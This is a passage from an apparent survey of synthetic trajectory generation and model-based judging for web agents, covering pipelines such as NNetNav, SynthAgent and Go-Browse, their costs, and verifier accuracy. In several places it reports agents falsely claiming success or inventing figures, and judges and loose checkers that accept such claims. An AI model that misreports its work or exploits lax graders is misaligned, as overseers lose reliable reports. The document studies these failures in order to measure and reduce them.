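InSTA's published examples include "View the latest fabric designs by Timorous Beasties studio" and "Browse fonts suitable for a children's book". An agent can satisfy either by opening a page or two, and it is hard to say when the second is finished. Because only successful attempts become training data, filtering then favours the easiest tasks. InSTA's agent did best at finding contact details, opening hours and weather forecasts, and badly at comparing products, which requires remembering several pages. The student is therefore trained on many lookups and few comparisons. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that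 automatic methods need to get better at producing complex tasks.

Safety rules create another gap in the training data. An agent on live websites should not buy things or post comments, so InSTA bans tasks that change a site. The Fara pipeline stops before the agent pays, sends a message or enters personal information. In our cable task, it could demonstrate every step up to the cart but not the checkout. Awadallah and colleagues warn that their model may behave unexpectedly in these later steps because it has no examples of them.

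*Activity Frames* objects more generally that a synthetic demonstration exists only if the generating agent can finish the task, so routines behind a login are underrepresented. These routines include much of the office work that Meta tried to record from its employees. Lù and Reddy could let their agent edit and delete things on WebArena's self-hosted sites, but someone had to build those sites first.

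### Do students ever pass their teachers?

The prices in this literature exclude the cost of developing the teacher model. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers probably also bought tasks and practice websites, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent. Distillation lets developers who could not pay for this human work themselves benefit from some of it at a low price.

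Filtering a teacher's attempts can make the student more reliable than the teacher. Suppose a teacher chooses at random between two routes through a website and succeeds half the time because only one route works. The judge keeps only the attempts that took the working route, so a student that imitates them could succeed nearly every time. But if the teacher never completes a certain kind of task, the student has no successful attempts at it to imitate.

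The clearest claim that a student model outperformed its teacher comes from a later version of InSTA. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, Trabucco and colleagues built the dataset using Qwen3-235B and other models, with a separate copy of Qwen3-235B as the judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 10,500 successful attempts, and its success rate on 3,000 new tasks from the same pipeline rose from 11.5% to 56.9%. Lù and Reddy cite this result as a case of a student outperforming its 235-billion-parameter teacher.

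Those percentages come from the Qwen3-235B judge, which had also selected the training examples, so the student had practised what this judge accepts. The researchers also used three other judges. The student beat two of the three larger models it was compared with under three of the four judges, but under only two on WebVoyager, whose tasks did not come from the pipeline. The student clearly improved a great deal, but whether it passed its teacher depends on which judge is used.

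Elsewhere, Lù and Reddy's student trails its teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, on all five benchmarks, by 5.7 points on MiniWoB and by 31.9 on the longer office tasks. Fara-7B is harder to compare with its teacher, a team of models that Awadallah and colleagues did not include in the same comparison. They did test simpler agents built on single models. The GPT-5 and o3 agents beat Fara-7B on all four benchmarks, while Fara-7B beat the older GPT-4o agent on three and nearly tied it on the fourth. On WebVoyager, a model judge gave Fara-7B 73.5%, but human graders hired through Browserbase gave it 62%.

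A better general model can be a worse teacher. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 45.4% of Lù and Reddy's map tasks, compared with 78.0% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did better when the researchers limited how long it could reason. A developer therefore has to test possible teachers on the actual tasks before paying for thousands of attempts. A laboratory whose model is the strongest has no better teacher to use, so it can train only on that model's own successes and failures.

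## Exploring first, then describing what was done

Pipelines that start from a task discard most of the attempts that fail it. An agent can avoid some of this waste by exploring a website without a task. A second model then reads the record of the agent's actions and writes an instruction that those actions would satisfy. This is called hindsight relabelling, and the resulting task is known to be possible because the agent has already done it.

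### A path through the shop

Suppose an agent exploring our example shop searches for white USB-C cables, filters by rating, opens the second result, chooses white and adds the cable to the cart. A labelling model could write the instruction "put a white USB-C cable with at least four stars in the cart", which makes the path a successful demonstration of that instruction. The label shouldn't specify the cheapest cable, though, because the agent never compared prices.

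In the notation used earlier, the explorer produces a trajectory without its instruction, and the labeller supplies one afterwards:

$$(o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T) \;\rightarrow\; (\hat g, o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T).$$

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for exploring a site before describing the task. A model that writes tasks from a home page may ask for something the site doesn't allow, such as deleting somebody else's post. It also can't mention things it hasn't seen, such as one programmer's contributions to a project, several pages away from the home page.

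Lù and Reddy point out a drawback of exploring first and writing the instruction last. The instruction can't come with a hint for the judge, whereas their own tasks include one.

### Too many paths

Most paths through a website serve no purpose that anyone would describe. An agent choosing at random might read the returns policy, open the product page for a lamp and then change the currency. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SynthAgent*, counted an average of 46 clickable or editable elements on the WebArena pages they explored. If every page offered 46 choices, there would be about 2,100 paths of two actions and 206 million of five.

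NNetNav uses a language model as the explorer and tells it to behave like an invented user of the site. Every four actions, the labeller writes an instruction for the path so far, and a judge model checks whether the two match. If they don't, NNetNav abandons the path. Otherwise it saves the path as a demonstration and lets the explorer continue, up to 40 actions. The reasoning is that a long, sensible task usually consists of shorter sensible ones. In the shop, the instruction for the first four actions might be "find white cables with at least four stars", and the instruction for the first eight might be "put a white cable with at least four stars in the cart".

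In a small trial on WebArena, this rule ended more than 60% of the explorations after 16 actions, saving up to 24 more actions on each. It probably also loses some good tasks, since comparing products can look aimless at first.

Murty and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B in every role and collected about 10,300 demonstrations on 15 live sites and the five WebArena sites. They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Demonstrations from the WebArena sites raised its WebArena score from 1.0% to 16.3%, and those from the live sites raised its WebVoyager score from 4.4% to 35.2%. In both cases, the explorer had visited the websites used in the test. When trained only on demonstrations from the live sites, the 8B model scored 9.5% on WebArena.

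A smaller experiment compared the two orders, using GPT-4o mini to produce equal numbers of demonstrations. The student scored 4.2% on WebArena after training on task-first data and 7.2% after training on NNetNav data. It scored 6.0% when the researchers kept NNetNav's instructions but had the model attempt them afresh. More than half of the advantage therefore seems to come from better instructions and the rest from NNetNav's original paths, although differences this small could be due to chance.

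Hindsight relabelling can also work without a stronger teacher. Llama 3.1 8B explored the WebArena sites 1,000 times, labelled and judged its own paths, and produced 302 demonstrations. Training on them raised its score from 1.0% to 5.3%. All the improvement came from the shop and the map, and the model still solved no tasks on the other three sites.

### Starting from one click or a rough idea

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids long aimless paths by labelling one action at a time. A program clicks through a site's elements and records the page before and after each click. GPT-4o first describes the step, for example "click the dropdown to display options", and then proposes a larger task that might include it, such as changing the application's settings. GPT-4o then attempts that task from the beginning. In the shop, one click on the colour menu could lead to the task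 of ordering a white cable. The click is certain to work, but the rest of the task is a guess, so the task is no longer guaranteed to be possible.

Sun and colleagues keep the failed attempts too. GPT-4o scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and training samples attempts in proportion to their scores, so an attempt that scores 5 appears five times as often as one that scores 1. On phone tasks that require planning, this worked better than treating all attempts equally or keeping only complete ones.

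Training on 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on WebArena from 7.5% to 10.8%. Training on the same number of task-first trajectories resulted in 7.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 241 tasks, which would mean OS-Genesis added about eight successes.

Pahuja and colleagues' pipeline, Explorer, starts with a vague task and makes it more specific while browsing. In their example, GPT-4o looks at Amazon's home page, proposes finding the day's deals and takes a first action. After every action it rewrites the task to match what it has found, and it ends up at the checkout with a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off. Another model call then writes the final instruction based on the whole path, and a judge checks the result.

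Explorer made 175,000 attempts and kept 94,000 successful trajectories from 49,000 web addresses. That averages fewer than two per address, so the collection covers many sites but little of each.

Pahuja and colleagues trained two small models on about 30,000 of the trajectories and tested them on 83 Mind2Web-Live tasks. Phi-3.5V's success rate rose from 2.4% to 18.1%, a gain of 13 tasks, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 14.5% to 19.3%, a gain of four. A quarter of the data produced much of the improvement, and adding the rest helped more gradually.

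On Mind2Web's own test, the Qwen model got 49.5% of steps right after training on Mind2Web's human demonstrations, and 54.3% after training on both those and Explorer's machine-made trajectories. After training on Explorer's trajectories alone, it got 43.0%, though the test favours the human data because both come from the same collection.

### Keeping a map of the site

NNetNav's explorations are independent of one another, so many of them reach the same easy-to-find pages. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) instead builds a graph of the site, with web addresses as nodes and the paths between them as edges. Once one agent has found a shop's order history, for example, later agents can start from there.

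At each page, Go-Browse has one agent look for neighbouring pages worth visiting and others look for tasks to do on the page itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries each proposed task up to three times, and Go-Browse drops the task if a judge rejects every attempt. Cheaper models then make further attempts at the remaining tasks, some starting from that page and some from the home page. Starting on the right page helps weak models most, because finding it is often the hardest part. Go-Browse writes each instruction before the attempt rather than relabelling the attempt afterwards, but its agents have already explored the page by then.

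The researchers explored 20 pages on each of the five WebArena sites and collected 9,504 successful trajectories. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.3% to 21.7% on WebArena. The same base model reached 18.8% when trained on NNetNav's data. The researchers report p = 0.094 for the difference between 21.7% and 18.8%, so it could be due to chance.

Two further tests support parts of the design. When the agents wrote 30 tasks per site from a single page, they reached 183 different web addresses across the five sites. Spreading the same number of tasks over 15 pages raised this to 260. Checking whether tasks were feasible reduced the number of steps by 13%. These tests measure coverage and efficiency, not how much the student learned.

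The training transferred poorly to other websites. On Online-Mind2Web, the student completed 16 of 300 tasks (5.3%), compared with 12 (4.0%) for the student trained on NNetNav data.

*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explores a site more thoroughly. It puts each new page in a queue, along with the path that led to it, and visits pages near the home page first. It also carries a list of what it has found from page to page, so it doesn't have to rediscover the search box each time. It opens menus to find hidden options and tries nearly all the fixed controls, but samples only a few items from changing lists. In the shop, it would test every filter but open the pages for only one or two cables.

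AutoSurfer writes each task from the whole exploration path. For example, a click on "Add to cart" doesn't show why the customer wanted the product, but the full path also includes the search and the filters. A second agent then carries out the task, with the original path as a hint.

A Qwen model trained this way solved 24.2% of 194 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.6% for one trained on SynthAgent data, a gap of nine tasks. AutoSurfer could collect up to 1,000 tasks per site, twice SynthAgent's limit, so the amount of data may explain some of the gap. The two methods also differ in exploration, task writing and hints, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

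*Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) gives separate evidence that exploration itself helps. It reports that agents on Android phones completed a larger share of tasks when the model that wrote the tasks had explored first. Training on the resulting data also produced better agents.

### Cleaning the task and the path

An explorer's path is often a poor example to imitate. On WebArena's Reddit site, Faisal and colleagues' student scored 11.5% after training on the raw exploration paths and 34.6% after training on the refined ones. There were only 26 tasks, so these scores represent three and nine successes. The instruction for one raw path was to view the comments on a post, but the path also included editing the post and writing comments. The refined version included only searching for the post and reading the page. Detours explain only part of the gap, because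 the exploring agent also never scrolled, so its raw paths contained no examples of scrolling.

NNetNav replaces aimless clicks in its recorded trajectories by asking a model which action would best suit the new instruction on each page. However, the next page in the recording still results from the original click, so it may not match the new action. For the main dataset, Murty and colleagues also had the model attempt each instruction twice more and kept the best of the three trajectories.

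SynthAgent revises the task as well as the path. Like OS-Genesis, it writes tasks from single actions, but a model first sorts the controls on each page into groups, such as search, account and cart. The explorer tries up to two controls from each group, so it doesn't spend most of its actions on a long product list.

While an agent attempts the task, a model changes the instruction only if the instruction mentions something that doesn't exist, an essential detail is missing or the agent is stuck. In one example, the agent was supposed to sort search results for vitamin supplements by price but couldn't reach the right category, so the model changed the task to finding the lowest listed price under "Health & Household". If our shop had no braided white cables, a request for one might become a request for any white cable.

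After such a change, the first part of the path may belong to the old task. A model therefore reads the finished record and removes irrelevant steps or, rarely, swaps two of them. SynthAgent doesn't replay the edited path. In one task that required sorting by price, the model removed 19 repeated clicks on a broken sorting control. The edited path is shorter, but it no longer shows the student that the control failed.

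Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data from different versions of the pipeline and tested it on 226 WebArena tasks:

| Version of SynthAgent | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No revision of the task or path | 15.9% | 36 |
| Revises only the path | 15.9% | 36 |
| Revises only the task | 16.8% | 38 |
| Revises both, but doesn't group the controls | 17.3% | 39 |
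| Full version | 20.8% | 47 |

Either kind of revision makes little difference alone, but the two together add 11 tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the task makes it achievable but leaves a messy path, which the second stage repairs. This is plausible, though the numbers are small.

Their own run of Explorer did much worse. It lowered the student's score from 8.8% to 4.4%, and 68% of its trajectories hit the 30-step limit. They attribute the poor result to how often Explorer changed the task, which was 8.6 times per trajectory, compared with twice for SynthAgent. But the original Explorer ran on public pages without logins, where its successful trajectories averaged 7.7 steps, while the new run averaged 20.5 on WebArena. The new run is good evidence that Explorer adapts badly to WebArena, but it doesn't show that the original 94,000 trajectories have the same problem.

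SynthAgent also helped less when the student was a newer model. On Online-Mind2Web, training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average success rate across three judges from 18.7% to 24.1%. Under GPT-5.1, the strictest judge, the rate rose only from 14.7% to 15.0%, or one more task out of 300.

*SynWeaver* (August 2026) repairs the task and the path together while the agent attempts the task. The agent then continues from the repaired version, so it can still find out whether the new task works.

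### Labels that fit too easily

A label written afterwards can be so vague that almost any path satisfies it. One of Pahuja and colleagues' examples asks the agent to browse Target's autumn home decor and explore a variety of items. Another asks it to find a particular dance music event, save it and share it on Twitter, which sounds more like a list of the explorer's clicks than a person's request. They acknowledge that exploration sometimes produces incoherent tasks, such as viewing many products with no apparent intent to buy one.

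The label can also describe a better path than the agent took. Suppose the agent searches for a white cable but adds a black one to the cart because it never changes the colour setting. If the summary of that step records only that the agent added a cable, the labeller may describe the cable as white. In NNetNav, the labeller and the judge both read summaries instead of the pages, so the same omission can mislead both.

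Impossible instructions may hurt training more than unnatural ones. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 500 human-written phone tasks and trained agents on the results. Those agents did worse than agents trained on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data, possibly because some of the human-written tasks didn't suit the current state of the apps. Still, agents trained on 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories reached only a little over 80% of the success rate of agents trained on 1,000 human demonstrations.

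Exploration also leaves out some of the tasks that task-first methods leave out. On live sites, NNetNav's exploring agent is not allowed to log in or submit content, and Explorer stops at logins and payments.

### What the trajectories cost

Exploration has made trajectories considerably cheaper than human recordings:

| Source | Cost per trajectory |
|---|---|
| Mind2Web, recorded by people | $0.85 |
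| AgentTrek, from written tutorials | $0.55 |
| Explorer, successful trajectories only | $0.28 |
| SynthAgent | $0.13 |
| Go-Browse, successful trajectories only | $0.10 |

At these prices, Explorer's 94,000 trajectories cost about $26,000, while Go-Browse cost $975.57 in all. Go-Browse's successful trajectories average only about four steps, so it cost roughly 2.5 cents per step, compared with 3.6 cents for Explorer. This difference is smaller than the one in the table.

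The cost also depends on the websites. When Wang and colleagues ran Explorer on WebArena with GPT-4.1, each attempt cost $0.22 and 30.5% succeeded, or $0.72 per success. That is more than two and a half times Explorer's original price and not much less than what Mind2Web paid people.

These figures cover model use but not the researchers' time or the work of building the WebArena sites. Nearly half of Go-Browse's cost, $466, was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which proposed tasks and tested whether they were feasible. Another $221 was for GPT-4o, which judged the attempts.

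## Judging whether an attempt succeeded

A checker tests one task, so a programmer has to write another for every new task. A model judge can grade any task that somebody can describe in words. It reads the instruction and a record of the attempt, then returns a verdict, where 1 means success:

$$V(g, o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The checker for our cable task looks up the cart in the shop's database. A judge usually has only the pages the agent saw, and must work out from them whether the right cable is in the cart and whether the agent missed a cheaper one. The main judge designs differ in which parts of the record of the attempt they use.

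### What the judge reads

The simplest design judges an attempt mainly by the page where the agent ended up. In 2024 Pan and colleagues gave a model the agent's thoughts and actions along with the final page, either as a screenshot or as a written description of the screenshot. Their best judge agreed with WebArena's own checks on 80.6% of attempts, according to *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). In the cable task the final page is the cart. It shows the colour and price but probably not the rating, and it can't show whether the shop sold a cheaper cable.

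The judge that comes with the WebVoyager benchmark receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 by default if there are too many, but not the list of actions. In the benchmark's own test on 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human judgments 85.3% of the time. It did worse on Online-Mind2Web, where Xue and colleagues measured 73.9% agreement using GPT-4o. The final-page design reached about 78% for the same five agents, so showing the model more pages didn't help. Long attempts overloaded the WebVoyager judge (OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots), and it tended to accept false claims in the agent's final answer.

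Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to avoid both problems. A model first lists the key points of the task, which for the cable would include the colour, the rating and the lowest price. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps only those above a threshold. It bases its verdict on the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, without relying on the agent's final answer.

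With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager design and 79.5% for the final-page design. It needs at least one model call per screenshot, which is expensive for long attempts. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots. This version needs only two calls to a larger model and reached 87.0% agreement.

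Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which selects separate screenshots for each requirement of the task. It has ten steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the instruction alone. The rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points.
2. The model rates every screenshot's relevance to every criterion.
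3. Software keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. The model records what those screenshots show.
5. It drops any criterion whose condition didn't arise, such as "if white is sold out, choose grey".
6. It compares the rubric's assumptions with what the site actually offered.
7. It scores the criteria using the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed.
8. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the cart.
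9. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
10. It reports where the attempt went wrong and what kind of error it was.

Before step 7, the model also scores the criteria using only the agent's text. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning system improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%, a discrepancy a person could easily miss.

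About half of the verifier's improvement during development came from better rubrics. Early rubrics often included requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues also stopped using a single model call to both write and score the rubric, because the model had been choosing criteria that the agent already met.

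All this makes the Universal Verifier slow and fairly expensive. An attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, though many of them can run at the same time.

### How to measure a judge

Suppose people label 100 attempts, of which 40 succeeded, and a judge then grades the same attempts:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 30 | 10 | 40 |
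| Really failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, here 30/42 or 71%. It matters most for rejection fine-tuning, because the passed attempts become the training data. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes, 30/40 or 75%. The other 25% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, 12/60 or 20%.

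The judge and the people agree on 78 of the 100 attempts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge passed the same number of attempts at random. Here $p_e = 0.42 \times 0.40 + 0.58 \times 0.60 = 0.516$, so $\kappa = (0.78 - 0.516)/(1 - 0.516) \approx 0.55$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

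As with the Fara judges, precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With success rate $s$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sR}{sR + (1-s)F}.$$

If the agent succeeded on only 10% of its attempts, the same judge would have a precision of 29%. Therefore, precision measured on one agent or set of tasks may not hold for another.

### Twelve judges against expert labels

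Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories on five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena, from agents built on four models. Six experts labelled the trajectories, and the researchers compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 judges. Each judge used Pan and colleagues' design, NNetNav's design, or a simpler one that reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final page.

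The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the final page's accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. If a developer kept the attempts it marked as successful for training, about three in ten of them would be failures. The judges did best on WorkArena's basic office tasks, where GPT-4o's precision was about 94%, and worst on tasks that depend on images.

The NNetNav judge had a precision of only 52.5%, even with a newer model than the one NNetNav used. Its precision is probably higher on NNetNav's own demonstrations, because NNetNav writes each instruction after the attempt, so more attempts succeed, and a higher success rate raises precision.

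Many of the errors came from the judge accepting the agent's claims. In one task, the agent was supposed to open the product in the second row and second column but opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, and said so, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

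Xue and colleagues' WebJudge later did better on the same trajectories. With o4-mini, it reached 82.0% precision, partly because it was strict. On WebArena, for example, it passed 33.3% of the Claude agent's attempts, whereas the experts had passed 55.1%. If its overall WebArena precision of 81.2% held for that agent, it passed only about half of the attempts that the experts had passed.

### When the checker is wrong

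Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own hand-written checks with the expert labels. The checks had a precision of 83.8%, well above that of the 12 judges, but their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected almost half of the attempts the experts considered successful.

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the checker rejected the answer because it had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly. Errors like this can change which agent appears better. Experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's, but the checks passed 25.6% of GPT-4o's and 29.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

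Looser matching causes the opposite error. *Surfer 2* counts 45 WebArena tasks that require an exact match and 176 in which the answer only has to contain a certain phrase. An agent could pass one of the 176 with an answer that contains the phrase but is otherwise wrong.

Checks that inspect a site's stored data seem to make fewer errors than checks that match text. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, mostly because of the checker and sometimes because the task was broken. The checker was at fault in 5 of 23 WebArena cases, while the audit found no errors in 24 cases from WorkArena, whose programs test the state of the business software. These samples are small, but the difference is plausible because a database record doesn't vary with how an agent words its answer.

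Correcting a checker by hand also requires rules. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers went through every failure but changed a verdict only if evidence showed that the agent had met all the requirements, so an agent that only said it had submitted a form still failed. They relied first on the site's records, then on screenshots from before and after each action, and only later on the agent's own notes.

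### Microsoft's verifier against older designs

Rosset and colleagues tested three judge designs on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 attempts, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106 on Online-Mind2Web. The table shows how well each judge's verdicts matched those labels:

| Set and measure | WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) |
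|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: false positive rate | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Internal: false negative rate | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Internal: kappa | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Browserbase: false positive rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Browserbase: false negative rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Browserbase: kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed attempt, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. This tradeoff is usually good for choosing demonstrations, because a developer can generate more attempts to replace those wrongly rejected. The wrong rejections would still bias the training data if they were mostly on one kind of task.

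The internal result probably overstates the verifier's accuracy. Its designer improved it over 32 experiments by measuring agreement with internal labels, which followed the same guidelines as the verifier. The false positive rate of 0.08 on the Browserbase set is therefore a better estimate for new tasks.

The Browserbase labels have a different problem, which is that the annotators could revise them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They first judged each attempt on their own, but the table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and it missed 62% of the successes. The published rates imply that the annotators labeled about 30 of the 106 attempts as successes at first, and about 17 after reading the verifier's reasoning.

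Some of those changes were clearly right. One task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator initially passed the attempt because the agent had set the correct filters, but the verifier's explanation identified a cheaper car visible in the results. Other annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation. Of the 34 verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The experiment can't show how many of those 31 attempts a new annotator would also judge failures without seeing the verifier's reasoning.

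Another comparison suggests that the verifier is too strict. It passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's attempts on WebVoyager, while human graders in an earlier test by Awadallah and colleagues passed 62%. The two tests may have used different attempts, but if the human figure is right, the verifier missed at least 39% of the successes.

### Why a better model wasn't enough

The Universal Verifier used a newer model than the other two judges, so Rosset and colleagues also tested those two with GPT-5.2. On the internal set, the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but its false negative rate rose from 0.33 to 0.57 and its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

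This is likely because the stronger model was stricter but had the same evidence. Suppose the screenshot showing the cable's rating is missing from the judge's input. A lenient model accepts the attempt as if the rating were high enough, and a strict one rejects it. Switching from the lenient model to the strict one therefore mostly replaces false positives with false negatives. The two effects were less balanced on the Browserbase set, where the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate fell by 32 points and its false negative rate rose by only six.

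Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not the model running it. Their other tests suggest that both matter. When GPT-4o ran the whole verifier, kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 when it ran the WebVoyager design, but the false positive rate was still 0.36. With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.68 and marked no failed attempts as successful in that test.

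*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models as judges in one simple design, where each model reads the last five screenshots and the text of every action and thought. Three people independently labelled each of 1,019 attempts on websites, phones and desktop computers, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5.

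Opus 4.8 correctly judged 69.7% of 284 difficult attempts, most of which were ones the annotators had disagreed on. A judge that rejected everything would have had about the same accuracy, because about 70% of the attempts were failures, but it would have recognised none of the successes. Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of both successes and failures. Some weaker models accepted almost everything, and one Qwen model recognised only 1.5% of the failures.

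In about two-thirds of their errors, the judges marked an incomplete task as successful. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written, which helps explain why an agent that wrongly claimed success could fool them.

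Voting among several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the top three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge. Running the same judge twice with some randomness changed 6–9% of verdicts.

Judging the 1,019 attempts with Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents each. Sun and colleagues consider that too expensive for training runs that need millions of judgements. The smaller run considered earlier, with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, would cost about $6,300 to judge, which is small compared with the cost of building the tasks. Sun and colleagues also trained cheaper judges on about 100,000 verdicts on which several strong models agreed. The larger judge scored 85.6% on the full set at a small fraction of the cost of Opus 4.8, but 62.7% on the difficult attempts.

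### What counts as success

People who watch the same attempt often disagree about whether it succeeded. The two Browserbase annotators gave the same verdict on 79.6% of attempts before they saw the Universal Verifier's output and on 82.5% afterwards. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. It could fall even though agreement rose because the annotators rejected more attempts the second time, which made agreement by chance more likely.

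Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the labels annotators gave after reading its verdict, where kappa was 0.58. On the annotators' original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

Expert labels can be doubtful too. A Microsoft expert rechecked 30 randomly chosen attempts labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench and rejected eight of the labels. In one case, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened a mattress advertisement that showed a phone screenshot. With only 30 attempts checked, the share of all the benchmark's success labels that this expert would reject could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

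If AgentRewardBench's labels are too generous, the original 12 judges are even less precise than they appear, and some of the successes that WebJudge missed may have been failures. But the expert applied Microsoft's own guidelines, so the eight cases could also reflect a stricter definition of success.

Many of these disagreements can't be settled by looking more closely at the screen. If a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, some people would accept it and others wouldn't. Rosset and colleagues decided that using a different booking site is usually acceptable, as is rounding $5.95 to $6, but adding an unrequested warranty is not. An agent that gives the right answer without finding it on the pages fails in OSReward but would pass most of TimeWarp's checkers.

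A developer has to choose such rules before using a judge, and the choice can greatly change the results. For example, GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier.

### Judges that look for themselves

A recording may not contain the evidence a judge needs, because pages don't always show what the site has stored. Some newer judges therefore start where the agent stopped and look for more evidence. In the cable task, such a judge could reopen the cart to check its contents, then sort the catalogue by price to look for a cheaper cable.

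In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a judge called VAGEN that starts with the easiest evidence to get. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did, but not the agent's plans or explanations. If that isn't enough to decide, it checks earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer itself only if those aren't enough either.

The researchers tested VAGEN as a judge of attempts at desktop tasks by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of attempts, compared with 84.7% for a judge given the action history and the last 15 screenshots and 73.8% for one given only the final screenshot. It agreed with the benchmark's test scripts on only 83.1% of attempts. The researchers attribute the difference largely to scripts that rejected valid solutions.

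Cui and colleagues argue that the approach works because checking a task is easier than doing it. To buy a book, an agent has to search, order and pay, but a judge can check the purchase by looking at the order page. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks but judged 83.1% of the attempts correctly. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a judge that marked every attempt as successful would also have been right 55.9% of the time. Checking also isn't always easy. For example, to confirm that a cable is the cheapest, the judge has to repeat most of the agent's search.

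The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can also abstain. It first explores the app to find out where information is stored, then lists the task's requirements and looks for evidence that each was met. It accepts evidence such as a saved file or a database entry, but not the agent's own report. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge abstains and the researchers count the attempt as a failure.

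They compared it with an ordinary judge based on the same model:

| Environment | False positive rate, ordinary judge | False positive rate, VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

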